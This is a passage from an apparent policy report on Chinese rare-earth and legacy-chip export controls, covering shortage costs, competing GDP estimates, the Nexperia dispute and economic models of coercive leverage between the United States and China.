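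The October rule closely resembles the American foreign direct product rule, except that Beijing based its claim on the material inside a product rather than on the tools used to make it. Both governments try to control sales between companies that may have no presence on their territory.

The main difference between rare earth controls and chip controls is that rare earth controls are harder to enforce. Only a few companies run advanced chip plants, and they depend on American suppliers for parts and service. Rare earths go to a great many workshops and assembly lines, and nobody can tell by looking at a motor where its dysprosium came from. The Carnegie Endowment doubted that China could soon match the reach of American sanctions, which rest on decades of practice. Rhodium Group reports that China's Commerce Ministry lacked qualified staff abroad for end-use checks, though it was working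 to fix this.

In Farrell and Newman's terms, China has the hub but is still building the institutions to exploit it. It can partly make up for this weakness because a magnet maker suspected of breaking the rule will need another delivery next month, and Beijing could withhold it without having to prove anything in court.

### Factories, weapons and prices

A carmaker uses up magnets with every car it builds, so a shortage stops production as soon as stocks run out. After the April 2025 controls, Ford shut down a factory and Suzuki halted production of its Swift. In India, Maruti Suzuki cut its production goals and Bajaj Auto warned that August could be a "zero month".

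European prices for dysprosium, terbium and yttrium also rose well above Chinese prices during 2025. The European price of yttrium, a material in jet engine coatings, rose by as much as 4,400 percent. Such price gaps give manufacturers who can buy at Chinese prices an advantage over foreign rivals, and give those rivals a reason to move to China.

Weapons makers are small customers with few alternatives. American manufacturers of guided missiles and space vehicles bought only about $43 million worth of magnets in 2017, according to Bogmans and colleagues. They name defence and carmaking as the sectors that the 2025 controls hit hardest. Fighter jets and other demanding equipment need neodymium or samarium-cobalt magnets because no others combine such strength with heat resistance. Among the Chinese cut-offs that Nassar and colleagues modelled, a samarium cut-off would do the most damage,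 $4.5 billion a year, mostly to makers of missiles and navigation instruments.

GDP is a poor measure of this kind of harm. Closing a missile plant for six months barely lowers GDP, but it matters a great deal to a government that expects to need the missiles.

### Does losing neodymium cost 2.2 percent of GDP?

Fishman's figure of more than $600 billion for a 30 percent disruption to the neodymium supply is hard to trace because he credits USGS researchers without naming a study. In the agency's own published model, Nassar and colleagues calculate that losing all Chinese neodymium for a year would cost $383 million, less than 1/1,500 of Fishman's figure and about a ninth of China's $3.4 billion in export earnings. On that estimate, a cut-off of neodymium alone would not have the lopsided effect that Fishman describes.

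Nassar and colleagues modelled each mineral separately, using data for 2023. They assumed that the United States lost all its net imports from one country for a year, then let prices rise and producers elsewhere use their spare capacity. They then traced the shortage through 402 industries and calculated the smallest overall adjustment that fitted the remaining supply. The estimated loss for neodymium is low because companies outside China now separate more light rare earths. Losing the heavier rare earths would cost more, at $1.8 billion for terbium and $1.6 billion for dysprosium. The worst case in the study is a South African halt to exports of rhodium, a metal used in catalytic converters, which would cost $64 billion.

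Fishman's figure of 2.2 percent may come from assuming that industries using rare earths would lose output in direct proportion to their loss of supply. Aguilar and colleagues calculate that these industries account for 4 to 7 percent of American output, where the upper figure counts everything they make. Thirty percent of 7 percent is 2.1 percent, which is close to Fishman's figure. This is only a guess, and the match may be a coincidence, but such a method would greatly overstate the loss because it doesn't account for firms finding other suppliers or saving scarce material for their most valuable products.

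The USGS model may understate the losses, because China could restrict many rare earths at once. Nassar and colleagues warn against adding up their separate estimates to cover that case. Bogmans and colleagues modelled an 80 percent cut in a country's supply of all rare earths and magnets. If firms had less than a year to adjust, GDP would fall by 1.5 percent in the United States, 1.8 percent in Japan and 1.2 percent in Germany. American car output would fall by 9 percent. The losses spread because carmakers and electronics firms buy from and sell to many other industries.

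Aguilar and colleagues considered a milder case, in which China cuts exports for 18 months by as much as it did in April and May 2025. They estimate that the United States would lose 0.3 to 0.6 percent of its output, or about 2 percent under a near-total ban with hardly any substitution. Fishman's figure is slightly higher than their estimate for losing almost all rare earths, although it supposedly describes losing less than a third of a single rare earth.

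| Estimate | What the United States loses | Time frame | Cost to the US economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fishman | 30 percent of its neodymium | Not given | 2.2 percent of GDP |
| Nassar and colleagues | All Chinese neodymium | One year | $383 million |
| Nassar and colleagues | All Chinese samarium | One year | $4.5 billion |
| Aguilar and colleagues | Part of its supply of all rare earths | 18 months | 0.3 to 0.6 percent of output |
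| Bogmans and colleagues | 80 percent of all rare earths and magnets | Under a year to adjust | 1.5 percent of GDP |
| Bogmans and colleagues | 80 percent of all rare earths and magnets | Over five years to adjust | Close to zero |

Other estimates are also low. Macquarie, an Australian bank, expected Chinese curbs on four rare earths and gallium to cost more than $1 billion a year, according to *China’s critical minerals curb has billion-dollar impact on US GDP*. An Atlantic Council exercise used $154 million as the cost of losing neodymium for a year. That matches a USGS figure that is weighted by the probability of a cut-off, so it understates what an actual cut-off would cost.

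The disagreement is mostly about how easily firms can switch to something else. Bogmans and colleagues tested this by varying only how easily the industries that buy rare earths can replace them with other inputs. That one change accounted for 97 percent of the gap between their short-run and long-run results. Nobody can measure ease of substitution well in advance, since it depends on what engineers manage to do under pressure.

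Fishman's broader point still holds for a wide cut-off that lasts about a year. Even a loss of 0.3 percent would cost the United States about $80 billion, more than 20 times what China earns from these exports each year. China might not lose much of that revenue, because scarcity raises the price of whatever it still sells. In one of the ECB models, the restrictions increase China's output for a while. However, this calculation leaves out American retaliation, and the advantage shrinks as buyers adapt.

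### Stockpiles, detours and redesign

Stockpiles can cover the first few months of a supply cutoff. Estimates of Western companies' inventories range from two to six months of supply. CSIS's *Deterrence Runs on Rare Earths* reports that the American government once stored up to five years' worth of strategic materials for a long war, but sold off its rare earths after the Cold War because it believed the market would supply them. USGS's *Rare Earths* (2026) lists possible government purchases for the 2025 fiscal year of 300 tons of neodymium-praseodymium oxide, 450 tons of magnet block and 60 tons of samarium-cobalt alloy. Such a reserve could protect weapons production for a time, but not the car industry.

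Rerouting through other countries helped American buyers get gallium and germanium, and there are signs that it happened with rare earths too. According to Chinese customs data, exports of the main restricted products to the United States in April and May 2025 were 69 percent below the 2024 average, but American data show imports down only 37 percent. Some goods may have travelled through other countries, though cargo already at sea could also explain part of the difference. China's October 2025 rule and its ban on resale to Japanese companies were both meant to stop such rerouting.

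Redesign takes longer, and two years seems to be about the minimum for developing a new motor or magnet. Renault and Tesla have reportedly removed rare-earth magnets from some models, and BMW has presented a production-ready motor without rare earths. These alternatives are often heavier or less efficient, which a carmaker can accept more readily than the designer of a fighter jet.

Beijing has a reason to restrain itself, because a total and lasting ban would do the most damage at first but would also persuade customers to invest in replacing Chinese supplies permanently. Aguilar and colleagues chose 18 months for their scenario because it is long enough to exhaust Western stockpiles but too short for large-scale substitution. A government that wanted to keep its leverage would probably prefer short, partial shortages, like those China's controls caused in 2025.

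### Japan after 2010

Japan has had the longest time to adapt. In September 2010, it detained the captain of a Chinese fishing boat after the boat and a Japanese coast guard ship collided near the disputed Senkaku Islands. China, which supplied more than 90 percent of Japan's rare earths, then reportedly stopped shipping them to Japan, though it never officially announced a ban. Japan released the captain.

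The economic damage was slight. World prices surged, but smugglers kept supplying rare earths, and Japanese firms stretched their supplies by recycling, dropping rare earths from less valuable products and adopting existing innovations sooner. In 2012 Hitachi unveiled a motor without rare earths and Aichi a magnet without dysprosium. *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* finds that China's restrictions in 2010 prompted so much innovation abroad that they may have helped the foreign industries they were meant to hurt.

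The Japanese government also committed 100 billion yen, about $1.2 billion, to foreign mines, stockpiles, recycling and research into substitutes. By 2025 Japan's dependence on China had fallen to around 60 percent. That progress was substantial, but it took 15 years and left China as the main supplier. Meanwhile, some Japanese magnet makers moved production to other countries where they could use Chinese materials freely, so that part of their production still depended on China.

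Beijing also learned from the 2010 embargo. Smuggling had undermined it, so Beijing cut the number of Chinese rare-earth producers from over 100 to six by 2016 and tightened its control over them. Because it had lost a case at the World Trade Organization, it also moved towards formal export law, which it could defend on national security grounds. The licensing system that hurt Ford in 2025 was partly a response to the failures of 2010.

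Both sides had prepared by January 2026, when China restricted dual-use exports to Japan during a dispute over Taiwan. Major Japanese carmakers briefly paused production and some prices spiked, but inventories and other suppliers limited the damage, and Aguilar and colleagues saw no broad or lasting disruption. Japan remained vulnerable in heavy rare earths. Its imports of raw dysprosium fell by 82 percent in the first half of 2026, according to a Global Times headline that presented the figure as proof of Japan's reliance on China.

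Japan's experience also helps explain why the models differ on how vulnerable the country is. Bogmans and colleagues applied the same 80 percent cut to each of six economies, and so ranked Japan as the most exposed. Aguilar and colleagues accounted for what Japan had done since 2010 and found it less vulnerable than the United States.

### New plants in 2026

Only production outside China can end the dependence, and building it is slow. Estimates that Aguilar and colleagues collected put the wait at around five years for a refinery and eight for a mine. According to Econofact's *Can the U.S. Reduce Its Reliance on Imported Rare Earth Elements?*, an American processing industry will take a decade or more to develop, even with the help of tariffs.

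The leading American company is MP Materials, which operates the Mountain Pass mine in California and is expanding magnet production in Texas. The Pentagon has invested in it, and a second magnet factory is on the way. South (2026), in *Expert Reveals China's Rare Earth Chokehold*, put its annual revenue at about $275 million and its operating loss before depreciation at $36 million. Investors nevertheless valued the company at around $12 billion, evidently because they expect years of government support. Other developers, such as USA Rare Earth, are further behind.

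New producers have good reason to fear low prices. China has flooded the market before, and a mine that is profitable during a shortage can go bankrupt once the shortage ends. In February 2026 the United States hosted ministers from more than 50 countries and proposed a price floor, a minimum price backed by tariffs on cheaper imports.

Rhodium Group objects that a price floor helps mines and refineries but raises costs for the companies that buy from them. A European carmaker paying the higher price would have to compete abroad with Chinese cars built from cheaper materials. Governments might then extend the tariffs from rare earths to magnets, then to motors and turbines, and quarrel with their allies at each step. Rhodium would rather governments support demand or compensate manufacturers for the extra cost.

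For the next few years, China can probably cause another shortage like the one in 2025, especially of heavy rare earths. Buyers will have larger stocks and more alternatives each time, but Congress has set 2035 as the deadline for American independence from Chinese rare earths.

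## How control of legacy chips gives leverage

Legacy chips give China a second way to stop foreign factories, and in October 2025 it did so with an export ban on a single company. AI chips make up less than 1 percent of the nearly one trillion chips sold each year. The great majority of the rest are legacy chips, usually defined as those made with a process of 28 nanometres or larger. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission prefers to call them "foundational" because many are recent designs that do not need finer circuits. Even an AI processor needs many legacy chips to work.

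### Why a cheap part can stop a car line

The average car contains more than 1,700 legacy chips. Some are small processors, but many are diodes and transistors that cost a few cents and switch a current or absorb a voltage spike. They are used in the control units that run the brakes, windows or engine. If one part is missing, the supplier cannot finish the control unit, and the carmaker may be unable to finish the car. Electric cars are more exposed to shortages because they contain more electronics, according to electrive's *Automotive industry warns of production disruptions amid semiconductor crisis* (2025).

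Another company may make an equivalent diode, but the carmaker can't use it immediately, because engineers design a circuit board around particular parts and the carmaker has to test and approve any replacement. The European carmakers' association said in October 2025 that approving new suppliers and building up their production would take "several months", according to European Rubber Journal's *ACEA calls for immediate resolution to critical chip supply shortage*. Stocks of the chips in question would last only a few weeks, so a cut-off does its damage in the months after they run out and before replacements arrive.

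The pandemic showed how large that damage can be. North American carmakers cut production by more than 4.3 million vehicles in 2021 and 2022 because they lacked legacy chips, many of which cost only a few dollars. By one estimate, the global car industry lost over $210 billion in revenue in 2021 alone. The shortage arose without an embargo, after carmakers cancelled orders because they expected weak sales and demand for home electronics then exceeded what chip plants could make.

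### Chinese-owned fabs and plants in China

A fab prints circuits on a silicon wafer. Another plant then cuts the wafer into chips, seals each one in a package with metal contacts and tests it.

China had 34 percent of the world's capacity to fabricate legacy chips in 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission cites a forecast of 47 percent for 2027 and thinks the share could pass half by 2030. These figures cover foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, so they leave out firms such as Texas Instruments that manufacture their own. China also had 30 percent of the world's packaging and testing capacity in 2022, compared with 4 percent for the United States.

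American companies buy little directly from Chinese-owned fabs. Those fabs supplied just 2.8 percent of the legacy chips that manufacturers used, according to a Commerce Department survey in January 2024. But more than two-thirds of the manufacturers' products contained at least one chip from a foundry in China, and 44 percent of the companies could not tell whether their products did.

Trade statistics don't reliably show where chips were fabricated, because they mostly record where a chip went through its last stage of production. A chip fabricated in Shanghai counts as Malaysian if it was packaged in Malaysia, and a German chip counts as Chinese if it was packaged in China. By this measure, 9.4 percent of US integrated circuit imports came from China in the first half of 2025.

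Relying on Chinese-owned fabs carries different risks from relying on plants in China. Beijing can stop exports from any plant on its territory, whoever owns it. Chinese ownership of a plant abroad gives Beijing no such legal power, but the owner may be able to move technology and production to China over time. The Dutch chipmaker Nexperia faced both risks because it had a Chinese owner and relied on a plant in China.

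### The Nexperia dispute

Nexperia, based in Nijmegen, ships more than 110 billion simple chips a year. It makes wafers in Hamburg and Manchester. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of its European-made chips went to China for finishing and re-export, according to BBC's *China to ease chip export ban in new trade deal*. They went mainly through a plant in the southern city of Dongguan. The Chinese company Wingtech owns Nexperia, and Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, was also Nexperia's chief executive.

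In December 2024 the United States put Wingtech on its Entity List of companies that need a licence to receive American technology. In June 2025 American officials told the Dutch government it was "almost certain" that Nexperia would have to replace Zhang, according to minutes quoted in Dutch News' *US officials had warned about "problematic" Nexperia in June* (2025). On 29 September 2025 BIS issued its affiliates rule, which extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, including Nexperia.

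A day later the Dutch economy minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, which no minister had used since 1952. For a year, Nexperia could not move parts of the business or dismiss executives without his permission. The Dutch government justified the order in *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) by saying that Zhang had improperly transferred assets, money and technology to a foreign entity. The American rule probably influenced at least the timing. *Dutch government intervened to safeguard continuity of Nexperia* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Zhang had resisted changes that would have let Nexperia qualify as a fully Dutch company and escape the restrictions. On 7 October an Amsterdam court suspended Zhang and put Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. Members of Nexperia's board had brought the case, and the Dutch government denies any part in it.

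China had already responded on 4 October, when its Commerce Ministry prohibited Nexperia's Chinese unit and its subcontractors from exporting certain finished parts, according to Nexperia's *Update on company developments* (2025). The ministry had no authority over the fabs in Hamburg and Manchester, but it still had leverage over them because most of their output had to pass through Dongguan.

Volkswagen, which used Nexperia's chips only inside parts from other suppliers, warned that it might have to stop production briefly. The French parts maker Valeo was more confident about the coming weeks. Honda halted its plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and adjusted production in the United States and Canada. This affected about 110,000 vehicles in North America, according to a memo to dealers reported in CDG News' *Honda trims profit outlook as tariffs and Nexperia fallout disrupt production*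 (2025). Honda expected the shortage to cost it 150 billion yen, or nearly $1 billion, and blamed its reliance on a single supplier for some components. The losses were far smaller than during the pandemic, but the ban had stopped a car plant on another continent in less than four weeks.

### A truce between governments, a split company

Under the truce, which eased the export ban, China agreed to let Nexperia's Chinese plants resume trade, and the United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year from 10 November 2025, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025). The Dutch minister also suspended his order on 19 November, but the court's measures stayed in force.

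By then the company had split in two. Pandaily's *Nexperia China Issues Statement on Wafer Supply Disruption* (2025) reported the Chinese unit's announcement that the Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan on 26 October. Headquarters replied that it had not stopped all wafer shipments and was offering alternative supply routes. Carmakers feared that the stocks in China would run out by mid-December. Lifting the ban could not restore the old chip supply, because the Chinese unit lacked wafers and the Dutch side had lost its largest packaging plant. In February 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found the production chain severely disrupted and ordered an investigation (*Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*).

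Both halves then began replacing what they had lost. The Chinese unit started looking for other wafers in the last quarter of 2025 and began early production with Chinese partners in July and August 2026. Its head expected the three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of the year, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. The Dutch side is adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and with outside manufacturers.

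The dispute over control was unresolved at the end of 2026. Nexperia is suing Wingtech for $2 billion, partly for building a separate supply chain in China. Wingtech rejects the allegations, according to Global Times' *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit* (2026), although the head of the Chinese unit had described such a supply chain in September.

On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to stop interfering and allowed the court-appointed managers to approach possible investors. Wingtech puts the maximum fines at €300 million. It plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China, where a Dongguan court froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets in August. According to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026), Wingtech also says the managers proposed letting it keep the Chinese companies and giving outside investors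 control of the rest. The managers deny that they are currently trying to split up the company.

### Are legacy chips a chokepoint?

China does not have the near-monopoly on legacy chips that Fishman's first test requires. It has about a third of the foundry capacity for them, compared with about 90 percent of magnet production. Several large companies outside China make the kinds of parts that Nexperia sells. S&P Global's *Is the automotive industry facing another chip crisis?* lists Onsemi and Infineon for diodes and Texas Instruments for standard logic chips.

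Fishman's second test is whether buyers have a short-term substitute. That depends on the part and how long they can wait. A car line with one approved source has no substitute for the first few weeks but usually has one after several months. Nexperia's parts are among the easier to replace because they are standard. Chips designed for a single application take longer to replace. If China withheld a large part of its total output, other makers would probably run out of spare capacity, and new fabs take years to build.

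Magnet buyers generally have to wait years for a substitute. Rhodium Group doubts that many countries could rebuild the industries that turn critical minerals into components, even if they had the materials, because margins are low and the work needs experienced staff and specialised suppliers.

Fishman's third test compares the harm to each side. The Nexperia ban passed it at first, since Honda alone expected to lose nearly $1 billion while China held back one company's exports. But the harm to China grew. Nexperia's Chinese unit lost its European wafers, and industry insiders told Yicai that competitors had probably taken some of its customers.

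A broad export ban would be much more awkward for Beijing. Chinese customers provided up to 85 percent of SMIC's revenue in 2024, so many of its chips that leave China presumably do so inside finished electronics. A ban on loose chips would miss these, while a ban that included finished products would severely damage China's own electronics exports. China's factories also still buy foreign legacy chips, which gives Washington some counter-leverage. Using it would hurt American companies, since Chinese customers accounted for 19 percent of Texas Instruments' revenue and 25 percent of Onsemi's in 2024. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sees no comparable costs for China in restricting critical minerals.

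### Will the leverage grow?

China accounted for 55 percent of the world's planned investment in new legacy-chip capacity in 2024. Its last published targets were a 56 percent share of the international semiconductor market and an 80 percent share of its own, according to the Office of the United States Trade Representative's *Notice of Action* (2025).

Extra capacity does not give China leverage if it uses the chips itself, and its electronics makers already buy nearly a quarter of the world's legacy chips. The greater danger to other countries is that cheap Chinese chips will drive out the alternative suppliers they would need if China imposed an embargo. This has started to happen in some product lines. Powerchip of Taiwan is moving into other products because of Chinese competition. The market share of Wolfspeed, an American maker of silicon carbide chips for electric cars, fell from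 62 percent in 2021 to 33 percent in 2023, and the company filed for bankruptcy protection in 2025. TSMC is reportedly giving up gallium nitride chips, which are used in radar and power supplies. The Chinese company Innoscience already leads that market, and China also controls the supply of gallium.

Chinese suppliers will probably gain market share more slowly in cars than in consumer electronics. Carmakers tend to keep a chip supplier for decades, while electronics makers often use standard parts that are easy to replace. During the pandemic shortage, the Chinese company GigaDevice tripled its revenue with a copy of a European microcontroller that fitted the same sockets.

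The forecast of 47 percent also depends on companies building what they have announced. SMIC said in November 2024 that it was avoiding new projects because it expected weak demand. Chinese fabs have expanded partly with foreign equipment, which American rules still largely allow for legacy production. The United States and its allies could slow the expansion by withholding that equipment, if they could agree to.

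American tariffs have changed the dependence little so far. In December 2025, after an investigation under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which covers unfair foreign practices, USTR announced a tariff on Chinese semiconductors on top of the existing 50 percent. The new rate is zero until 23 June 2027, when it will rise to a level USTR has yet to set. The new tariff covers chips, wafers and similar parts, but not the cars and appliances that contain them. A separate 25 percent tariff on certain semiconductors, introduced in January 2026, also left out finished products initially, according to JD Supra's *Blank Slate or Bargaining Chip?*.

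A procurement ban may do more for weapons makers. From 2027 the US government cannot buy chips from SMIC and two Chinese memory makers, or products that contain them. But most defence suppliers in the Commerce Department's survey did not know where their chips came from, so they will find it hard to comply.

For now, legacy chips add only modestly to the leverage China has from minerals. They let Beijing hurt a foreign industry within weeks, but buyers can recover sooner than they could from a loss of heavy rare earths. Some of the damage would overlap, because a car plant that has already stopped for lack of magnets loses little more from a shortage of diodes. The extra harm would fall mainly on makers of goods that need many chips but few strong magnets, such as some medical and telecoms equipment. That harm could last for years if enough foreign fabs close. Until then, China could probably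 repeat the 2025 ban against another company that packages its chips in China, but it would gain less from repeating it against Nexperia, because the company's Dutch side has been preparing to manage without the Dongguan plant.

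## Comparing the damage: size, speed and duration

Cut-offs of AI chips, magnets and legacy chips cause different kinds of harm at different speeds, so market shares alone cannot show which side would lose more if each cut off the other's supplies. Economists who study coercion compare threats by how much the target would lose if the supplier carried them out.

### What a threat is worth

Maggiori's lecture slides, *Geoeconomics* (2026), illustrate the idea with ASML. Washington wants ASML to stop selling machines to Chinese chipmakers such as SMIC. It has no direct authority over the Dutch firm, but it can threaten to stop American suppliers from serving it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ASML earns 100 a year now and would earn 70 without its Chinese customers and 20 without its American suppliers. ASML would give up the Chinese customers, because it would rather earn 70 than 20.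 Losing its American suppliers would cost it 80, so it would accept any demand that cost less than that. The 80 measures Washington's power over ASML.

A demand can be worth far more to the state that makes it than it costs the company that obeys. When ASML obeys, it loses some sales, but the Chinese chip industry loses machines that it cannot buy elsewhere. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) defines "micro-power" as the most that a target will give up, and "macro-power" as the value that the coercing state gets from what the target then does.

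Clayton and colleagues also show why a government would want to combine its threats. In their model, a company buys from several suppliers and can cheat any of them, for instance by taking delivery and not paying. A company that cheats one supplier loses only that supplier if they act separately, but loses all of them if a government coordinates their response. They prove that combining every available threat never leaves the government worse off. The company may gain too, because suppliers will trust it with larger orders when it has more to lose by cheating. By the same reasoning, a state might sell more governed chips to a buyer that would lose several kinds of supply if it tampered with them.

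Threatening to cut off two goods at once adds more when the goods can replace each other. A Chinese AI company can buy chips or rent them abroad. Suppose it earns 100 with both options, 90 with only one and 20 with neither. Closing one option costs it 10, but closing both costs it 80. A carmaker needs both magnets and diodes, so a shortage of either stops the production line and a second shortage does little more harm. Washington therefore gains a lot by closing sales and rentals together, while Beijing gains little by withholding both parts from the same factory.

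### Estimates of American and Chinese power

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses 2019 trade data to estimate how much a country's producers would lose if the United States or China stopped supplying them. It makes the same estimate for an American coalition that includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and for a coalition of China, Russia, Belarus, Iran and Syria.

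| Cut-off | Loss of producers' profits | Rough share of national income |
|---|---|---|
| United States cuts off China | 0.62 percent | 0.12 percent |
| China cuts off the United States | 1.05 percent | 0.21 percent |
| American coalition cuts off China | 4.22 percent | 0.84 percent |
| Chinese coalition cuts off the United States | 1.11 percent | 0.22 percent |

The last column is a rough conversion based on profits being about a fifth of income in the simplest reading of their model.

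Acting alone, China can hurt American producers more than the United States can hurt Chinese ones. With its allies, the United States has nearly seven times as much power over China as it has alone, and almost four times as much as China's coalition has over the United States. China's partners add hardly anything to its power. As in chipmaking, most of the American advantage comes from other countries' cooperation, which the United States cannot fully count on.

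These figures are of little use for judging particular chokepoints. Clayton and colleagues combine all goods and non-financial services into one sector, and they note that this may hide Chinese control of rare earths. They assume companies can switch freely to the remaining suppliers but cannot build new industries, so the estimates apply to the medium term. They also assume that only one state uses coercion and that each target is so small that the state loses nothing by punishing it, but neither assumption holds in a contest with China.

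Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2026), in *Economic Power in International Trade*, rank the two countries in the opposite order. They modelled a near-complete break in trade in both directions, assuming that prices stay fixed and that firms find no new partners for 30 percent of the displaced trade. China would lose 1.37 percent of its economic activity and the United States 0.56 percent. About 60 percent of the Chinese loss would come from lost customers, which Clayton and colleagues do not count. Lost customers explain only part of the difference, because without them China would still lose about 0.55 percent and the United States about 0.35 percent.

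A complete break in trade would hurt China more than an American refusal to sell. An exchange of chip and mineral controls would affect much less trade than either, so its outcome depends on how easily buyers can replace those goods.

### Why power rises steeply near monopoly

Economists usually measure substitution with a number called the elasticity, written here as s. If one supplier's price rises by 1 percent relative to another's, buyers reduce their relative purchases from it by s percent. A high s means buyers switch easily.

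When s is constant and greater than 1, a short calculation gives the cost of losing suppliers. The cost of the input, raised to the power 1 − s, is a sum with one term for each supplier. Each term's share of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. If suppliers with a combined share w disappear, a fraction 1 − w of the sum remains. Undoing the power gives:

new cost = old cost × (1 − w)^(−1/(s − 1))

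With s = 3, the exponent is −1/2, so the cost is inversely proportional to the square root of the remaining share. Losing 90 percent of supply leaves a tenth, whose square root is about 0.32, so the cost rises to about 3.2 times its old level. Losing 50 percent raises it to only about 1.4 times its old level.

| Share of supply lost | Cost multiple, s = 1.5 | Cost multiple, s = 3 | Cost multiple, s = 6 |
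|---|---|---|---|
| 34 percent | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 50 percent | 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 80 percent | 25 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 90 percent | 100 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 99 percent | 10,000 | 10 | 2.5 |

China has 34 percent of foundry capacity for legacy chips and about 90 percent of magnet production. If elasticity is the same in both markets, China's power over magnet buyers exceeds its power over legacy-chip buyers by much more than the ratio of the two shares suggests.

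A little diversification therefore helps a buyer most when it depends on a near-monopoly. With s = 3, reducing the dependence from 90 to 80 percent lowers the cost multiple from 3.2 to 2.2, while reducing it from 50 to 40 percent lowers the multiple only from 1.4 to 1.3. Clayton and colleagues apply this to finance, where the American coalition often controls more than 80 or 90 percent of the services a country buys from abroad. They argue that a rival with a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized economy withstand much of the coalition's pressure without coming to depend on the rival.

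A large increase in an input's price may matter little to the company that buys it. Suppose the input makes up 1 percent of a manufacturer's costs, and the manufacturer always spends the same share of its budget on it. If the input's price rises to 3.2 times its original level, total costs rise by a factor of 3.2 to the power 0.01, or about 1.2 percent. Even if the manufacturer had to buy the original quantity at the new price, its total costs would rise by only 2.2 percent. In this model, a near-monopoly on a cheap part gives a state rather little power.

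### Parts with no short-run substitute

The formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as buyers want at the old prices, and that buyers can use the replacements at once. Neither is likely in the first months of a cut-off. If each motor needs exactly one magnet and the other magnet makers have no spare capacity, a manufacturer that loses 90 percent of its magnets loses 90 percent of its output, even if magnets were only 1 percent of its costs.

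*Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks, and the Impact of Globalization* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) compares long-run and short-run losses in the $500 billion chip market. If chip productivity falls by 5 percent and everyone has time to adjust, chips become about 5 percent more expensive, which costs the world about $25 billion. In the short run, a 5 percent shortage of chips prevents manufacturers from making 5 percent of the roughly $5 trillion worth of goods that depend on them, a loss of $250 billion. The gap would be wider for basic chips, which are very cheap and go into many products.

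The larger figure is close to an upper limit. The loss is smaller if buyers have several suppliers or a competing product does not need the part, and it shrinks once higher prices direct the scarce parts to the most valuable products. But the larger figure is a better guide to the first weeks than the smaller one. Elliott and Jackson quote former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers, who imagined economists explaining that losing 80 percent of electricity could reduce output by no more than 3 percent, because electricity is only 4 percent of the economy.

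The 2011 earthquake in Japan offers some evidence. According to research that Elliott and Jackson cite, damage within the stricken region reduced the country's growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the total reduction was about 0.47 points because shortages spread to customers and suppliers elsewhere. The effect faded slowly over the following year.

Elliott and Jackson measure a state's power by the damage it can do to a target for each unit of damage to its own industries. On this measure, a state is strongest when it can withhold something that earns little at home but is needed by valuable industries abroad. Their example is China's rare-earth metals and magnets. The United States has a less favourable ratio in AI chips. China spent about five times as much on one weakened Nvidia chip, the H20, as it earned from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Elliott and Jackson also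 show that two countries can each have substantial power over the other through different supply chains.

### Two curves of harm

After a mineral cut-off, the annual rate of damage stays low for a few weeks or months while companies use up their stocks. It then rises steeply as factories stop, peaks within about a year, and falls as engineers redesign products and new plants open. In the IMF model by Bogmans and colleagues, the annual loss is close to zero after five years. The decline would be slower for heavy rare earths, and damage to weapons makers would stay near its peak for longer than damage to carmakers. A diode shortage would follow a similar pattern, but over months rather than years.

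A ban on AI chips does China almost no damage at first, because its data centres keep the chips they have. The damage grows in every year that the rest of the world adds computing power faster than China. It may also compound if AI systems help to develop their successors, or if companies short of chips lose customers and experience. The damage would start to shrink once China could make enough memory and advanced processors of its own, which is unlikely before 2030. A ban on rentals would add immediate damage, since rented access can end in a day.

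The exact shapes depend on the industry. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) lists the main factors as the cost of switching, the time buyers need to approve a new supplier, the size of inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity.

Whether a mineral cut-off or a chip ban does more damage can depend on the period being compared. In an invented example, a mineral cut-off does 10 units of damage in its first year, and the damage halves each year after that. A chip ban does 1 unit in its first year, 2 in its second, 3 in its third and so on. The chip ban does more damage per year from the third year, but its total doesn't overtake the mineral cut-off's until the sixth year, when it reaches 21 units compared with just under 20.

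### Do chip controls outlast rare-earth controls?

In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) asks whose leverage would have lasted longer if both sides had pushed their chokepoints to the limit in 2025. He compares the chokepoints on what he calls durability, replaceability, precision, feedback and sustainability, and judges that the American chip controls have the advantage on all five.

Durability is how long the damage lasts. Camba argues that rare-earth controls do most of their harm at the start, because high prices soon attract investment and government money. Chip controls keep Chinese companies from learning by working with the most advanced foreign technology, the way they did in telecoms and electric cars. Replaceability is how hard it is to find a substitute. Western countries have large rare-earth deposits and invented many of the refining methods, while American and allied companies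 control roughly 90 percent of the world's chipmaking equipment. Camba concedes that heavy rare earths will take longer to replace than light ones. His ranking on both dimensions agrees with the two curves.

His case is weaker on precision, which means hitting the target without hurting oneself. He points out that the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide rose by about 40 percent in August 2025 after a disruption to shipments, which hurt China's own magnet makers. But European prices of several restricted metals rose far above Chinese ones that year, and Beijing could use its licences to choose whom to hurt.

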